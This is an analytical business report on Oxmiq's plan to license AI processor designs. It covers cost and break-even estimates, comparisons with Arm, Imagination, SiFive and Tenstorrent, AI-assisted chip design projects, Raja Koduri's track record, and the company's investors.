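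A licence does not reduce the cost of masks. A full set costs over $1 million at 28 nanometres, over $10 million at 7 and around $40 million at 3, according to SemiAnalysis. An Oxmiq customer could save nearly $30 million on masks by choosing 7 nanometres instead of 3, almost as much as the licence saves on verification in the table. A company designing its own core could make the same saving without a licence.

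The $30 million for masks also allows for little going wrong. Wong and colleagues point out that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Intel's Ice Lake server chip needed six revisions, and by mid-2022 its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had been through 12 versions and still wasn't ready for volume production. These are extreme cases, and SemiAnalysis considers AMD and Nvidia much better at avoiding them, but a new design team is unlikely to match either company.

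If 80% of the table's spending on architecture, logic, verification, physical design and software goes on staff, and each engineer costs $370,000 a year with overheads, the in-house project needs about 180 engineers for three years and the licensed project about 83. The smaller team may matter as much to some buyers as the money saved, because a company new to chips might be able to hire 80 good engineers but not 180. A third of American semiconductor workers are over 55, and Wong and colleagues expect too few graduates to replace them.

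### How many chips before an in-house design is cheaper?

A licensee saves money at the start but pays a royalty on every chip. This example uses the totals from the table and also assumes a royalty of $250 per chip.

- The in-house design costs $300 million.
- The licensed design costs $175 million, plus $250 for each chip.
- The break-even volume is ($300 million − $175 million) / $250 = 500,000 chips.

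Above 500,000 chips, the in-house design is cheaper. The next table gives the development cost and royalty per chip at different volumes. It leaves out wafers, memory and assembly, which should cost about the same either way.

| Chips made | In-house, per chip | Licensed, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $6,000 | $3,750 |
| 100,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 500,000 | $600 | $600 |
| 1,000,000 | $300 | $425 |

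Few companies need 500,000 chips of one design. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that many would need 1 gigawatt, as much as the entire first phase of the data centre AM Intelligence Labs is planning. A 100-megawatt data centre would hold 50,000 chips, and a licence would save its owner $112.5 million after royalties. Peddie notes that accelerators for a site this size cost billions of dollars, so the saving isn't huge for such a buyer.

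Smaller buyers also have to compare the licence with merchant GPUs. Suppose a custom chip costs $10,000 less to manufacture than an equally useful merchant GPU costs to buy. A licensed design would then recover its development cost after about 18,000 chips, and an in-house design after 30,000. A company that needs 5,000 chips would spend less by buying GPUs, however good the licence terms are. On these assumptions, a licence is the cheapest option for between about 18,000 and 500,000 chips.

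That range narrows at both ends if Oxmiq supplies less software than assumed. If a licensee has to spend $110 million on software instead of $50 million, the licensed design costs $235 million. The number of chips the licensee must sell or install to beat merchant GPUs then rises to about 24,000, and the break-even with an in-house design falls to 260,000 chips.

A licence would probably most benefit medium-sized cloud companies and national AI projects that need tens of thousands of chips, or perhaps 200,000, and have no GPU design team. The largest AI companies have less to gain. OpenAI has developed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, and Anthropic is hiring engineers to design chips for its Claude models. Both might need so many chips that developing their own core would add little to the cost of each one. They would also own the core and could reuse it in the next generation,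 whereas a licensee would keep paying royalties.

The example doesn't fit small devices. No maker of a $200 home assistant would pay a $250 royalty, so Oxmiq would have to charge such customers far less per chip and rely on them selling millions of devices.

### How much time could a licence save?

A licence mainly shortens the work before layout, and it lets the customer's programmers start on software while the rest of the chip is still being designed. It doesn't speed up physical design or fabrication. Wong and colleagues put fabrication at three to four months.

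Finishing a chip earlier gives its owner more time to use it before it becomes obsolete. If the $10,000 advantage over a merchant GPU builds up evenly over four years of use, an extra six months is worth $1,250 per chip. For 50,000 chips, that would be $62.5 million, half as much as the licence saves on development.

But an in-house design may no longer take "several years". OpenAI announced in June 2026 that Jalapeño had gone from design to production in nine months, with help from its own AI models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team to tape-out. The two figures probably start at different points, and 16 months is the better one for a company that doesn't yet have a team. Even that is very fast, and OpenAI had Broadcom's experience and far more money than most of Oxmiq's likely customers, so those customers shouldn't expect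 to match it.

### Can 45 people design a GPU?

Oxmiq's plan depends on Koduri's argument that AI agents let a few senior engineers do the work of a larger team. At $370,000 per person, 45 employees cost about $17 million a year, so the Series A would last roughly two years, or about 17 months with 65 employees. A company with several hundred engineers would spend the same money in a few months.

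Oxmiq can employ so few people partly because it leaves physical design and manufacturing to customers. Its 45 employees must still be productive enough to develop all four products and then support customers. Verification is likely to be the hardest part, because customers want different versions of the core and each one needs testing.

Oxmiq has published no measurements of its engineers' productivity, but the best evidence from elsewhere supports Koduri's general point. OpenAI began using its GPT-4o model on Jalapeño in early 2025. Changes its models proposed eventually reduced the area of the standard logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector units and 10% in its matrix units, according to 郑. One redesigned multiplier was 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements, which is stronger evidence than a simulation.

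In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that, in work with AMD, its models had rewritten the logic code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU and improved combined measures of power, speed and area by up to 14%. Human engineers had already heavily optimised these blocks. OpenAI estimates that the work achieved about a year of normal design progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture.

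A small team could use the same methods to improve OxCore, and better tools help Oxmiq attempt a product that once needed hundreds of people. But they give it no obvious advantage over larger companies that can use them too, such as AMD, which starts with a mature GPU.

### The processor that AI agents designed

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, went further in November 2026 with Frostbite, a CPU whose architecture came from AI agents. The company's *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes agents that worked on everything from the instruction set and compiler to the final layout.

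Frostbite runs interaction nets, in which a program is a network of connected nodes and the processor executes it by rewriting pairs of nodes. Pairs that are ready for rewriting never overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer. A fast ordinary CPU, by contrast, has to work out which instructions depend on each other while it runs, because in most programming languages any part of a program may change a variable that another part uses.

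Architect Labs illustrates this with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five board. The program needs 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of steps that must run in order is only 262. On average, about 12 rewrites can therefore happen at once, without the programmer having to arrange it.

Humans chose 25 test programs, including sorting, compression and matrix multiplication. The agents could tune the design on ten and didn't see the other 15 until the final test. The agents read research papers, compared ideas in simple Python models and wrote a 141-page specification. The team deleted the specification after the first circuit design because many of its numbers were wrong. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and checked each one against a software model of the chip, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

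A cluster of four Frostbite tiles delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a conventional core, averaged over all 25 programs. The advantage was 6.02 times on the ten programs used for tuning and 3.83 times on the 15 unseen ones. The result on unseen programs is the fairer measure, and it is still a large gain, which suggests that the agents found improvements that also work on programs they didn't tune for.

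Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, so its power figures come from models. Architect Labs calls the rival core a modern superscalar CPU, one that can start several instructions per clock tick, but doesn't name it. TechSpot describes it as a simple in-order core, like those that phones use for light background tasks. Both descriptions can be true, but beating such a core is little evidence that Frostbite would beat the large cores in servers. Architect Labs also ran three of the tests at a 64th of their usual size, which could favour a chip that relies on small local memories.

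Frostbite can't run existing x86 or Arm software either. Its programs have to be written in Vine, a new language from the start-up Tendrils Compute. For a customer choosing between an AI-designed core and OxCore, this may be a bigger problem than the lack of silicon, since software is the largest item in the chip budget. The extra software cost of an unusual architecture could cancel out any savings on hardware design.

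Other AI-designed processors are closer to what Oxmiq's customers need. In August, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification written by two human architects. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, a stage OxCore reached in July after about three years. This comparison is too favourable to Redwood, because the two weeks probably exclude writing the specification, and Redwood's first version is for small devices such as robots. Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

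TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes an even quicker project, in which an agent from the start-up Verkor.io took a CPU from specification to layout in 12 hours. That CPU starts only one instruction at a time and is far simpler than a GPU, but software for it already exists because it uses the RISC-V instruction set.

### If design gets cheaper for everyone

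AI tools would reduce Oxmiq's costs, but they would also make it cheaper for other companies to design chips without a licence from Oxmiq. Suppose the tools halve spending on architecture, logic, verification, physical design and software, and leave every other cost unchanged.

| | Before | After AI halves engineering costs |
|---|---|---|
| In-house design | $300 million | $175 million |
| Licensed design, before royalties | $175 million | $117.5 million |
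| Saving from the licence | $125 million | $57.5 million |
| Break-even at a $250 royalty | 500,000 chips | 230,000 chips |

The in-house design would then cost as much as the licensed one did before. To keep the break-even at 500,000 chips, Oxmiq would have to cut its royalty from $250 to $115. It might be able to afford that cut, since its own engineering would also cost less.

Cheaper design should also bring in new customers. With the same $10,000 advantage over a merchant GPU, a licensed design would pay for itself after about 12,000 chips instead of 18,000. Probably many more companies need 12,000 to 18,000 chips than need 500,000. If AI tools improve gradually, Oxmiq could gain more of these small customers than it loses large ones.

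Architect Labs is aiming at the same small customers. It wants to make chip design available to anyone with a workload, without their becoming a chip company, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *New Firm Emerges from Stealth; Using AI to Democratize Custom Chip Design*. If that works for large AI processors, a customer could order a core designed for its own models and pay no royalty to Oxmiq. The new core would still need software, thorough testing and years of fixes. A licensor can spread those costs among many customers, so saving on them will probably remain a better reason to license OxCore than saving on circuit design.

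## Can licensing AI processor designs be a business?

Licensing could probably sustain a company of Oxmiq's present size with only a couple of new customers a year, but Koduri's ambition is much larger. "We would want to be the Arm of this next era," SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying. Arm took decades to reach its position, which depends on its own instruction set and on customers who sell billions of chips. Oxmiq has neither, and in 2026 even Arm began to offer chips as well as designs.

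### How Arm earns its money

An Arm customer pays an upfront fee for access to a design, then a royalty on every chip that contains it. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*, for the year to March 2026, explains that licensing each design to many companies lets Arm charge each one a fraction of what it would spend developing the design internally. For example, if a core costs $200 million to develop and ten customers pay $15 million each, then before royalties Arm recovers $150 million and each customer spends $185 million less than it would have spent alone.

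Arm's Total Access licence covers most of its designs and suits large chip companies. Its Flexible Access licence lets smaller companies try designs cheaply and pay most of the fee only when they commit to manufacturing. In March 2026 Arm had 56 Total Access licences, up from 44 a year earlier, and 329 Flexible Access licences, up from 314. Oxmiq might do well to copy Flexible Access, since a company is more likely to try an unproven core if trying it costs little.

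Arm's revenue for the year was $4.92 billion. Royalties brought in $2.6 billion of this and licences $2.3 billion, according to heise online's *ARM*. Licences then made up a larger share of revenue in the three months to September 2026.

| Source of revenue | $ million | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and other | 773 | +50% |
| Royalties | 670 | +8% |
| Total | 1,443 | +27% |

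The licence figure makes Arm's business look a little stronger than it is. AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings* attributes $209 million of it to an agreement with SoftBank, the Japanese group that owns nearly 90% of Arm. Other customers paid about $564 million. Licence revenue also varies with the timing of large contracts. That quarter it was about $100 million above management's expectation, partly because customers brought forward long-term commitments.

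Royalties are usually steadier, but they depend on how many chips other companies sell. Arm's fell from $715 million in the June quarter (Arm, 2026) to $670 million in the September quarter. High memory prices, which Arm couldn't control, were holding back sales of cheaper smartphones. Oxmiq would have the same problem if a licensee finished its chip but couldn't buy enough memory for it.

Arm earns very little on most chips. Its customers reported shipping more than 10 billion chips in the September quarter, and Arm's royalty averaged just under 7 cents per chip. That average covers both server processors and chips for sensors and household appliances, many of which sell for less than a dollar.

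Copying a design costs almost nothing. Arm's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 97.1% in the September quarter, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026). But its profit before tax for the last full year was $960 million, about 20% of revenue, because it employed an average of 9,024 people. A licensor has to keep spending its money on engineers, or its designs fall behind.

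### Why customers stayed with Arm

Arm's strength comes mainly from software. A program compiled for Arm's instruction set can run on a compatible chip from Qualcomm, MediaTek or Apple. Phone makers adopted Arm processors in the 1990s because they were cheap and used little power. As phones sold in enormous numbers, developers wrote more Arm software, which gave chip designers more reason to choose Arm. Arm now reports more than 22 million developers and 350 billion chips shipped. Its designs are in over 99% of the smartphones sold in its last financial year.

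Owning the instruction set also earns Arm money from companies that don't want its cores. Apple and Qualcomm design their own cores but still license the instruction set, because their customers' software depends on it.

Oxmiq can't charge for anything similar. RISC-V, which OxCore may use, is free to everyone, and OxPython is meant to let customers keep their programs in ordinary CUDA and PyTorch. CUDA compatibility should make OxCore easier to sell at first, but a licensee could then switch to a different processor for its next chip without rewriting those programs.

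Switching away from OxCore would take work, since a licensee would have firmware, tests and specially tuned kernels that work only with it. But that code would belong to a few dozen engineers at one company, whereas Arm's customers would have to persuade millions of outside developers to move with them. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with Arm, even if OxCore turns out to be an excellent processor.

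### Why Arm began selling chips

Arm has been moving towards more complete products for some years. It sells compute subsystems, which combine processor cores with the circuits around them and come already tested together. These save the customer work and earn Arm a higher royalty per chip than a core alone. Arm's annual report lists further steps that the company is considering or has taken, from finished layouts to chiplets and complete chips. Oxmiq would start partway along this path, because OxCore is closer to a subsystem than to a single core.

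Arm announced its first production chip, the AGI CPU, on 24 March 2026 (Arm, 2026). It developed the data-centre processor with Meta. Arm expects commercial deliveries to start in early 2027 and the chip to bring in up to $2 billion in revenue over the two financial years to March 2028. By the year to March 2031, it aims for $15 billion from the AGI CPU and $10 billion from designs, according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

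Under those targets, licensing would bring in less revenue than chips but more gross profit. Arm expects a gross margin of 30% to 40% on the first version of the chip, rising to 50% or more later. At 50%, $15 billion of chip sales would leave $7.5 billion, compared with $9.7 billion from $10 billion of licences and royalties at a 97% margin. Arm is adding chips alongside its licensing business because a royalty is only a small part of what a data centre pays for a processor.

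Meta employs plenty of chip designers and could have licensed an Arm core, but it signed up as the first customer for a finished Arm chip. Some buyers evidently would rather buy a finished processor than develop one from a licensed design. Oxmiq's likely customers have smaller engineering teams than Meta, so more of them may feel the same way.

Selling chips puts Arm in competition with its own licensees. eWeek's *‘A Defining Moment’* names Nvidia, Google and Amazon among them. Oninvest's *Arm's AI chip demand data overshadowed quarterly report* notes that Arm previously benefited from being a neutral supplier to the industry. In its annual report, Arm warns that customers who see a conflict may buy less, demand better terms, withhold their plans or switch to another architecture. It also lists risks that a pure licensor mostly avoids, such as manufacturing defects, unsold stock and large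 purchase commitments.

Arm's customers show little sign of leaving so far. Arm signed three more Total Access agreements and four more subsystem licences in the September quarter. But the chip has barely reached the market, and a company that decided in 2026 to stop using Arm would probably keep paying royalties for years on products it had already designed. Arm can also risk annoying its customers because they would find it hard to leave, a protection that Oxmiq would have much less of.

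### How many chips would Oxmiq need?

If Oxmiq charged a 5% royalty on a $5,000 chip, it would earn $250 per chip and need royalties on 400,000 chips a year to earn $100 million annually. That number depends heavily on the chip's price.

| Chip price | Royalty at 5% | Chips a year for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | 100 million |
| $500 | $25 | 4 million |
| $5,000 | $250 | 400,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | 100,000 |

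At Arm's average royalty of 7 cents a chip, Oxmiq would need about 1.5 billion chips. The best argument for a royalty business in AI processors is that their high prices make it possible at far lower volumes. The 5% rate is uncertain. A licensor could reasonably ask for more because the compute core is the most valuable part of an AI chip, but the first customers might offer less for an unproven core. At 2%, the $5,000 chip would bring in $100, and Oxmiq would need a million of them.

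Even 400,000 chips a year, at 2 kilowatts each, would need 800 megawatts of new data-centre capacity annually. One very large customer could account for all of them, but on the earlier cost estimates, designing its own core would become cheaper than licensing one after about 15 months. Oxmiq would be safer with eight customers that each make 50,000 chips a year, though it would have to keep signing new ones because each chip stays in production for only a few years.

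Staying in business is much easier than reaching $100 million. Oxmiq's current staff cost roughly $17 million a year, which two new licences a year would cover without royalties if each brought in $10 million upfront. A company of 100 people, Koduri's long-term ceiling, would cost $37 million a year, which two such licences and royalties of $250 each on 68,000 chips would cover. Koduri's preference for a small staff therefore makes licensing much more workable, provided that a small staff can also support the customers.

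Oxmiq will probably need upfront fees, software sales or another funding round before it earns meaningful royalties. New Arm licences typically add to royalties over the following one to two years, and those customers are often updating chips they already make. A company starting a new AI chip would probably take longer. If a customer signed in January 2027, reached tape-out in 16 months, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño, and then needed three or four months for fabrication, it would have its first chips in August or September 2028. Oxmiq would probably have spent its Series A by then.

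### Other companies that license processors

The British company Imagination Technologies, which licenses GPU designs, is the closest precedent. Apple used its designs in every iPhone from 2007 until 2017. In the year to April 2016, Apple paid Imagination £60.7 million, about half of Imagination's £120 million revenue. In 2017 Apple told Imagination that it would stop using the designs within two years because it was developing its own GPU. Imagination's shares fell more than 60% in a day, and the investment firm Canyon Bridge bought the company later that year for about £550 million. Apple signed a new licence with Imagination in 2020.

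Koduri knows this relationship well because he directed graphics architecture at Apple from 2009 to 2013. Imagination's history shows that companies will license GPU designs and that the income can support a substantial engineering company. It also shows the risk of relying on one customer for half of revenue. Apple sold so many phones that it could easily spread the cost of designing its own GPU across them, and a large AI company is in much the same position with its own chips.

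SiFive, a Californian company founded in 2015 by the inventors of RISC-V, licenses processor cores that use that instruction set. In 2022 it announced that Google was using one of its cores in data centres to manage the work of Google's own matrix-multiplication hardware. OxCore combines a managing processor with an AI engine, and the AI engine is harder to sell to a company like Google, which has its own.

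The Next Web cites SiFive as an example of a business built entirely on licensing cores. That is broadly true now, but in 2018 SiFive bought Open-Silicon, which designed custom chips for clients. SiFive sold that business to Alphawave for $210 million in 2022 to concentrate on cores, and the same year raised $175 million at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion. In October 2023 it laid off about a fifth of its staff. There is a real market for RISC-V cores, but even a well-funded leader has had trouble matching its costs to its income.

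Tenstorrent both sells AI hardware and licenses designs. In 2024 a Japanese research centre, LSTC, chose Tenstorrent's RISC-V processor and chiplet technology for an AI chip that Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, was to manufacture. By December 2024 Tenstorrent had signed customer contracts totalling almost $150 million. It has since put more effort into complete systems. *Tenstorrent Unveils Next-Gen Servers for Fast Tokens, No Disaggregation Needed* (Ward-Foxton, 2026) describes a server with 32 of the company's Blackhole chips. Typical customers are installing four to 32 of these servers.

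Making chips costs Tenstorrent far more than Oxmiq spends, but it helps Tenstorrent license its designs, because a prospective licensee can buy a Tenstorrent server, run its own models on it and measure speed and power before signing. Oxmiq can offer an FPGA for testing instead. Tenstorrent also competes with Oxmiq in licensing AI cores, so it is a little awkward that its chief executive, Jim Keller, sits on Oxmiq's board.

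The newest company in the field is Nuvacore, which three experienced processor designers founded in April 2026. By the end of November it was finalising a round of more than $200 million, in which Arm planned to invest, at a valuation above $2.2 billion. The two companies are also working on a wider technology partnership, according to *Ex-Apple veterans hit $2.2B valuation with backing from Arm* (Fried, 2026).

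Nuvacore is developing a CPU core. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nuvacore reveals unconventional Core First CPU IP design strategy* that the company plans to delay choosing an instruction set for as long as possible. That would suit a licensor, which could then offer similar cores to customers with different software. But chief executive Gerard Williams also talks about beating rivals with a first chip, so Nuvacore may end up selling processors instead. Dina (2026) reports in *Nuvacore raises over $200M at a $2.2B valuation to build AI-era CPUs* that the company has about 140 staff, and quotes Williams as saying the design is at a very early stage.

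Nuvacore is raising almost six times as much as Oxmiq's Series A and has three times as many people, mostly to develop one kind of core. Investors will clearly fund processor designs before anyone has manufactured them. Part of the reason may be the record of two Nuvacore founders, whose previous company, Nuvia, was bought by Qualcomm for about $1.4 billion in 2021 without having released a chip. A similar sale could reward Oxmiq's investors even if licensing never became a large business.

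Established companies can also license designs they already have. Shilov (2026), in *Intel licenses Atom-class x86 cores to startup*, reports that Intel has licensed a small processor core to the start-up RosaicLabs, Intel's first such deal in a decade. Peddie lists Arm, Imagination, Synopsys and Cadence among the companies competing with Oxmiq for a role in AI hardware. Synopsys and Cadence sell the software that most engineers use to design chips, so they already have contracts with nearly every company Oxmiq would approach.

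### Designing whole chips for large clients

Unlike companies that license designs, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek normally charge clients for engineering work on a custom AI chip and then for each finished chip. The client usually designs much of the compute core itself, as Google does for its TPUs. The supplier adds memory interfaces and fast links, turns the design into a layout and arranges the packaging. It then normally orders the chips from a foundry and sells them to the client.

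Selling custom AI chips is a much larger business than licensing designs. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI revenue for its financial year to early November 2025, four times Arm's total revenue for the year to March 2026. Broadcom's figure includes networking chips as well as custom processors. Marvell's revenue from all products was about $8.2 billion in the year to January 2026. MediaTek, which entered the market later, forecast in October 2025 that it would make about $1 billion in revenue from custom data-centre chips in 2026. AI spending has risen a lot since then, so all three companies' current figures are probably higher.

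A comparison using the same $5,000 chip shows why Koduri might want to join them. It assumes that a custom-chip firm earns a gross margin of 40%, the top of the range Arm expects from its first processor.

| | Licensing the core | Supplying the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per chip | $250 | $5,000 |
| Gross profit per chip | About $243 | $2,000 |
| Chips a year for $100 million of gross profit | About 412,000 | 50,000 |
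| Manufacturing bill for 50,000 chips | None | $150 million |

Supplying the chip brings in about eight times as much gross profit per unit. But unless the client paid in advance, Oxmiq would have to find $150 million for wafers, memory and packaging, more than four times what it raised in its Series A. Peddie suggests that customers could prepay for tape-outs and production capacity. A client that did so would be taking a considerable risk on a company with 45 employees and no manufactured chip, and would probably expect a lower price.

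Mistakes also cost Oxmiq more when it designs the whole chip. A licensee that connects OxCore to its memory incorrectly pays for the new masks, but a client whose chip Oxmiq designed will want Oxmiq to pay for the same mistake. A set of masks for a leading-edge chip could use up nearly all of the $35 million. Designing whole chips also requires physical-design and packaging engineers and people to manage suppliers, and Oxmiq's rivals have thousands of them.

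One advantage Oxmiq would have over those rivals is that it could supply the compute core and the chip together, which would appeal to companies that can't design either. Broadcom can help a client that has its own core, but a client without one has to find it elsewhere. SiFive tried combining cores with custom chip design and gave it up after four years, which is a reason for some caution.

SiliconANGLE says Oxmiq wants to carry out the plan "eventually". Waiting is sensible because Oxmiq first needs to license its core to chip companies, which will be less keen to buy from a future competitor.

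### MediaTek as investor and competitor

MediaTek's stake in Oxmiq would become more valuable if OxCore sold well. MediaTek could also offer OxCore to clients that lack a compute core of their own. Oxmiq would then earn a royalty, while MediaTek would earn the larger margin on the finished chip. Oxmiq also wouldn't have to pay for a physical-design team.

Oxmiq's and MediaTek's interests diverge once Oxmiq sells whole chips. Suppose a cloud company wants 50,000 processors at $5,000 each. Both companies would have a strong reason to bid. If MediaTek wins the contract and uses OxCore, Oxmiq receives $12.5 million in royalties. If Oxmiq wins it directly, it receives $250 million in revenue and perhaps $100 million in gross profit, while MediaTek gets only its share of any rise in Oxmiq's value.

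To use OxCore properly, MediaTek would have to tell Oxmiq what its clients need and which chips it is planning. It might withhold some of that information because Oxmiq could use it to bid against MediaTek. Broadcom and Marvell have a different worry, because licensing OxCore would send money and information to a company that MediaTek partly owns.

Such conflicts are not unusual in the chip industry. Samsung makes its own processors and also manufactures chips for competitors, and Arm now plans to compete with some of its best customers. At first, Oxmiq could avoid most conflicts by pursuing clients too small to interest MediaTek. But small clients need fewer chips, so the conflict would return if Oxmiq succeeded and took on larger ones.

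### Would enough customers buy a licence?

Supporters first argue that licensing gives customers more control. Peddie argues that customers want to choose their own silicon, memory and packaging, and to keep margins that now go to their suppliers. A medium-sized cloud company can't do this with merchant GPUs and can rarely justify its own GPU design team. Governments that want AI hardware under national control have another reason to buy a licence, and they may accept a higher cost for that independence.

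Arm's recent record gives supporters of licensing some good evidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can afford to design any processor they like, yet they are the largest contributors to Arm's data-centre royalties. Arm's share of the servers at the biggest cloud companies rose from 15% in 2024 to over 50% in 2025. These companies are evidently willing to license a core when it is good, the software already exists and designing their own would gain them little.

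Sceptics can answer that Google and Amazon license CPU cores but develop their own AI chips, because a better accelerator directly lowers the cost of running their models. The Next Web similarly notes that the largest buyers of AI processors have historically preferred to own their architecture. This rules out most of the customers that could each bring Oxmiq 400,000 chips a year.

Smaller companies are more willing to license, but many need too few chips to save money by doing so. By the earlier estimates, a licensed design costs less than merchant GPUs only if the buyer needs at least about 18,000 chips. The buyer also needs a team to finish the chip and enough confidence to wait two years or more for it. Broadcom and MediaTek would also want a company with that much money and patience as a client.

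The sceptics have the stronger argument about the largest buyers. Medium-sized buyers are harder to predict, because hardly anyone has offered them a complete GPU core for data-centre AI before, so their past choices are weak evidence of what they would do now. Two or three paying licensees could support Oxmiq for years. Eight with chips in volume production would bring in about $100 million a year, which is still only roughly 2% of Arm's revenue.

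## Who stands behind Oxmiq, and has anyone licensed its design?

By early December 2026, Oxmiq had not named a company that had licensed OxCore, and there was no public sign of a tape-out or a product containing it. Nearly all of Oxmiq's known commercial partners have a financial tie to it, which makes them weaker evidence of demand than outside customers would be. Until a licensee appears, Oxmiq's credibility depends largely on Koduri's reputation and the companies that have invested.

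### Koduri's record before Oxmiq

Koduri began designing graphics chips at S3 in the 1990s and joined ATI in 2001, though Christa, in *GPU Veteran Raja Koduri Challenges Nvidia's AI Dominance*, places his time at ATI in the 1990s. AMD bought ATI in 2006, and Koduri was chief technology officer of AMD's graphics business until 2009.

AMD's results in those years were uneven. The Radeon HD 2900 XT came out late, in May 2007, and used a lot of power. The Radeon HD 4870 followed in June 2008 at $299 and was good enough that Nvidia cut the prices of its larger, more expensive cards within weeks. Koduri deserves some share of both results, but large teams designed these chips, so his part is hard to isolate.

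Apple licensed GPU designs from Imagination when he worked there, which gave him useful experience of what a licensee needs. Apple didn't release its own GPU until four years after he left, so that GPU's success is weak evidence for or against him.

Koduri returned to AMD in April 2013 and took charge of a new, more independent graphics division in September 2015. Peddie associates him with the Radeon R9 cards, but the R9 290X went on sale six months after his return, too soon for him to have designed it. He was more clearly responsible for four later products.

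| Product | Launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 480 (AMD) | June 2016 | A popular mid-range card at $199, well below Nvidia's fastest |
| Radeon RX Vega 64 (AMD) | August 2017 | Roughly matched Nvidia's GTX 1080, which was almost 15 months older, but with a power rating of 295 watts against 180 |
| Arc A770 (Intel) | October 2022 | More than six months late, and roughly matched Nvidia's RTX 3060 with a chip 47% larger |
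| Ponte Vecchio (Intel) | January 2023 | A data-centre GPU for the Aurora supercomputer, which was due in 2021 |

The case against Koduri is that he had enough time to do better. He had led graphics at AMD for more than four years when Vega came out, and he had been at Intel for almost five when the A770 followed. Both chips needed more power or silicon than Nvidia's to reach a similar speed. The A770's software also handled many older games badly at launch. In February 2022 Intel told investors it would ship more than 4 million separate graphics chips that year, but dropped the target in July. Koduri's division lost $1.7 billion in 2022 on revenue of $837 million. Intel broke up the division that December, and he left three months later.

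In Koduri's defence, AMD had much less money than Nvidia. It spent about $1 billion on research and development in 2016, covering both CPUs and GPUs, while Nvidia spent almost $1.5 billion in its nearest financial year, mostly on GPUs. Intel had not sold a serious gaming card since 1998, so Koduri was building its graphics business almost from nothing. The business's losses included the cost of developing products not yet on sale. Intel's next Arc card, the B580, got good reviews in December 2024, and its architecture had been added to Intel's roadmap while Koduri was in charge.

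Intel's factories also caused much of Ponte Vecchio's delay. Intel had planned to make the main compute tiles on its own 7-nanometre process. In July 2020 it announced that the process was at least six months late, and it turned to TSMC instead. Koduri didn't run the factories, but he helped choose an extremely complicated design with 47 active tiles. Aurora didn't pass a billion billion calculations a second until May 2024.

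Koduri has repeatedly led teams that shipped working GPUs, but those GPUs were often late and less efficient than Nvidia's. A licensing company avoids factory problems and doesn't need to sell millions of cards, but efficiency and software still matter because a licensee pays for every square millimetre of OxCore and needs its programs to work. Ponte Vecchio was good preparation for OxQuilt, though Intel had far more engineers to solve the chip's packaging problems.

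Oxmiq's launch release also credited Koduri's team with more than 500 years of combined experience, hundreds of patents, and products that earned previous employers over $100 billion. Oxmiq had 25 engineers at the time, so the experience would average 20 years each, which is plausible. Most of the patents probably belong to companies such as AMD and Intel, because engineers normally assign their patents to their employers. The local newspaper Los Gatan took them to be Oxmiq's own. Their ownership matters because Oxmiq's business is licensing intellectual property.

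### What the strategic investors could gain

In the July release, Koduri described Oxmiq's new backers as "investors who own the supply chain". That fairly describes several of them, but none has announced that it will license OxCore, reserve manufacturing capacity for it or buy a chip containing it.

Samsung has the most ways to benefit. It sells memory, manufactures chips for other companies and designs its own phone processors. An OxCore licensee could use Samsung's foundry and buy its HBM. Samsung could also license OxCore for its own chips, as it already licenses AMD graphics technology for some phone processors.

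If OxQuilt made designs easier to move between foundries, Samsung might gain more than TSMC, which now makes most large AI chips. But customers could also leave Samsung just as easily. Samsung has also invested in Tenstorrent, so its stake in Oxmiq looks like one of several bets on alternatives to Nvidia.

MediaTek's stated interest is in devices. Lawrence Loh, a senior vice president, spoke of phones and cars in 2025 and of "on-device AI performance" in 2026. Data-centre processors, by contrast, could earn Oxmiq $250 each. But MediaTek sells hundreds of millions of phone chips a year, so even a $1 royalty on some of them would be valuable. A phone also needs a graphics processor, and the 2025 OxCore design lacked much of what graphics requires. OxCore would so probably have to sit beside a conventional GPU and replace, or work with, the AI circuits MediaTek already has. MediaTek also has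 reason to follow Oxmiq because Oxmiq plans to compete with it in custom chips.

Pegatron assembles electronics for other brands. If more companies had their own AI chips, Pegatron could win some of the work of building servers around them. Oxmiq Labs expects Pegatron to help take chiplet designs "from architecture to deployment". Pegatron is more likely to build servers for a licensee than to become one.

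Intel Capital's role is the least clear. The July release omits it from the opening list of investors, but later calls it a "strategic IP partner" that adds to Oxmiq's "design and engineering depth". Peddie counts it as an investor in the round, and Intel Capital published the release on its own website. Intel may have supplied technology in return for shares. Oxmiq had already licensed Intel's Endgame software, and a stake would let Intel profit from work it no longer used. Intel could also gain a foundry or packaging customer. Oxmiq hasn't published the terms, so it is unclear whether Intel Capital invested any cash.

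Four of the nine named backers are Taiwanese: MediaTek, Pegatron's venture arm, Darwin Ventures and CDIB-TEN, a joint fund with ties to chip companies in Taiwan and North America. They can introduce Oxmiq to manufacturers and possible customers, which is useful for a company with about 45 employees. But venture investors expect many of their companies to fail, and Samsung or MediaTek can risk a few million dollars on Oxmiq far more easily than a major product on OxCore.

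### The board and its adviser

Jim Keller joined Oxmiq's board with the Series A. Keller, one of the best-known chip designers, has worked on AMD's Zen processors, Apple's phone chips and Tesla's self-driving hardware. The other director named in the release is Ker Zhang, an existing member whose background Oxmiq didn't describe. Oxmiq didn't announce a board seat for Fundomo or Samsung, though lead investors in a Series A often take one.

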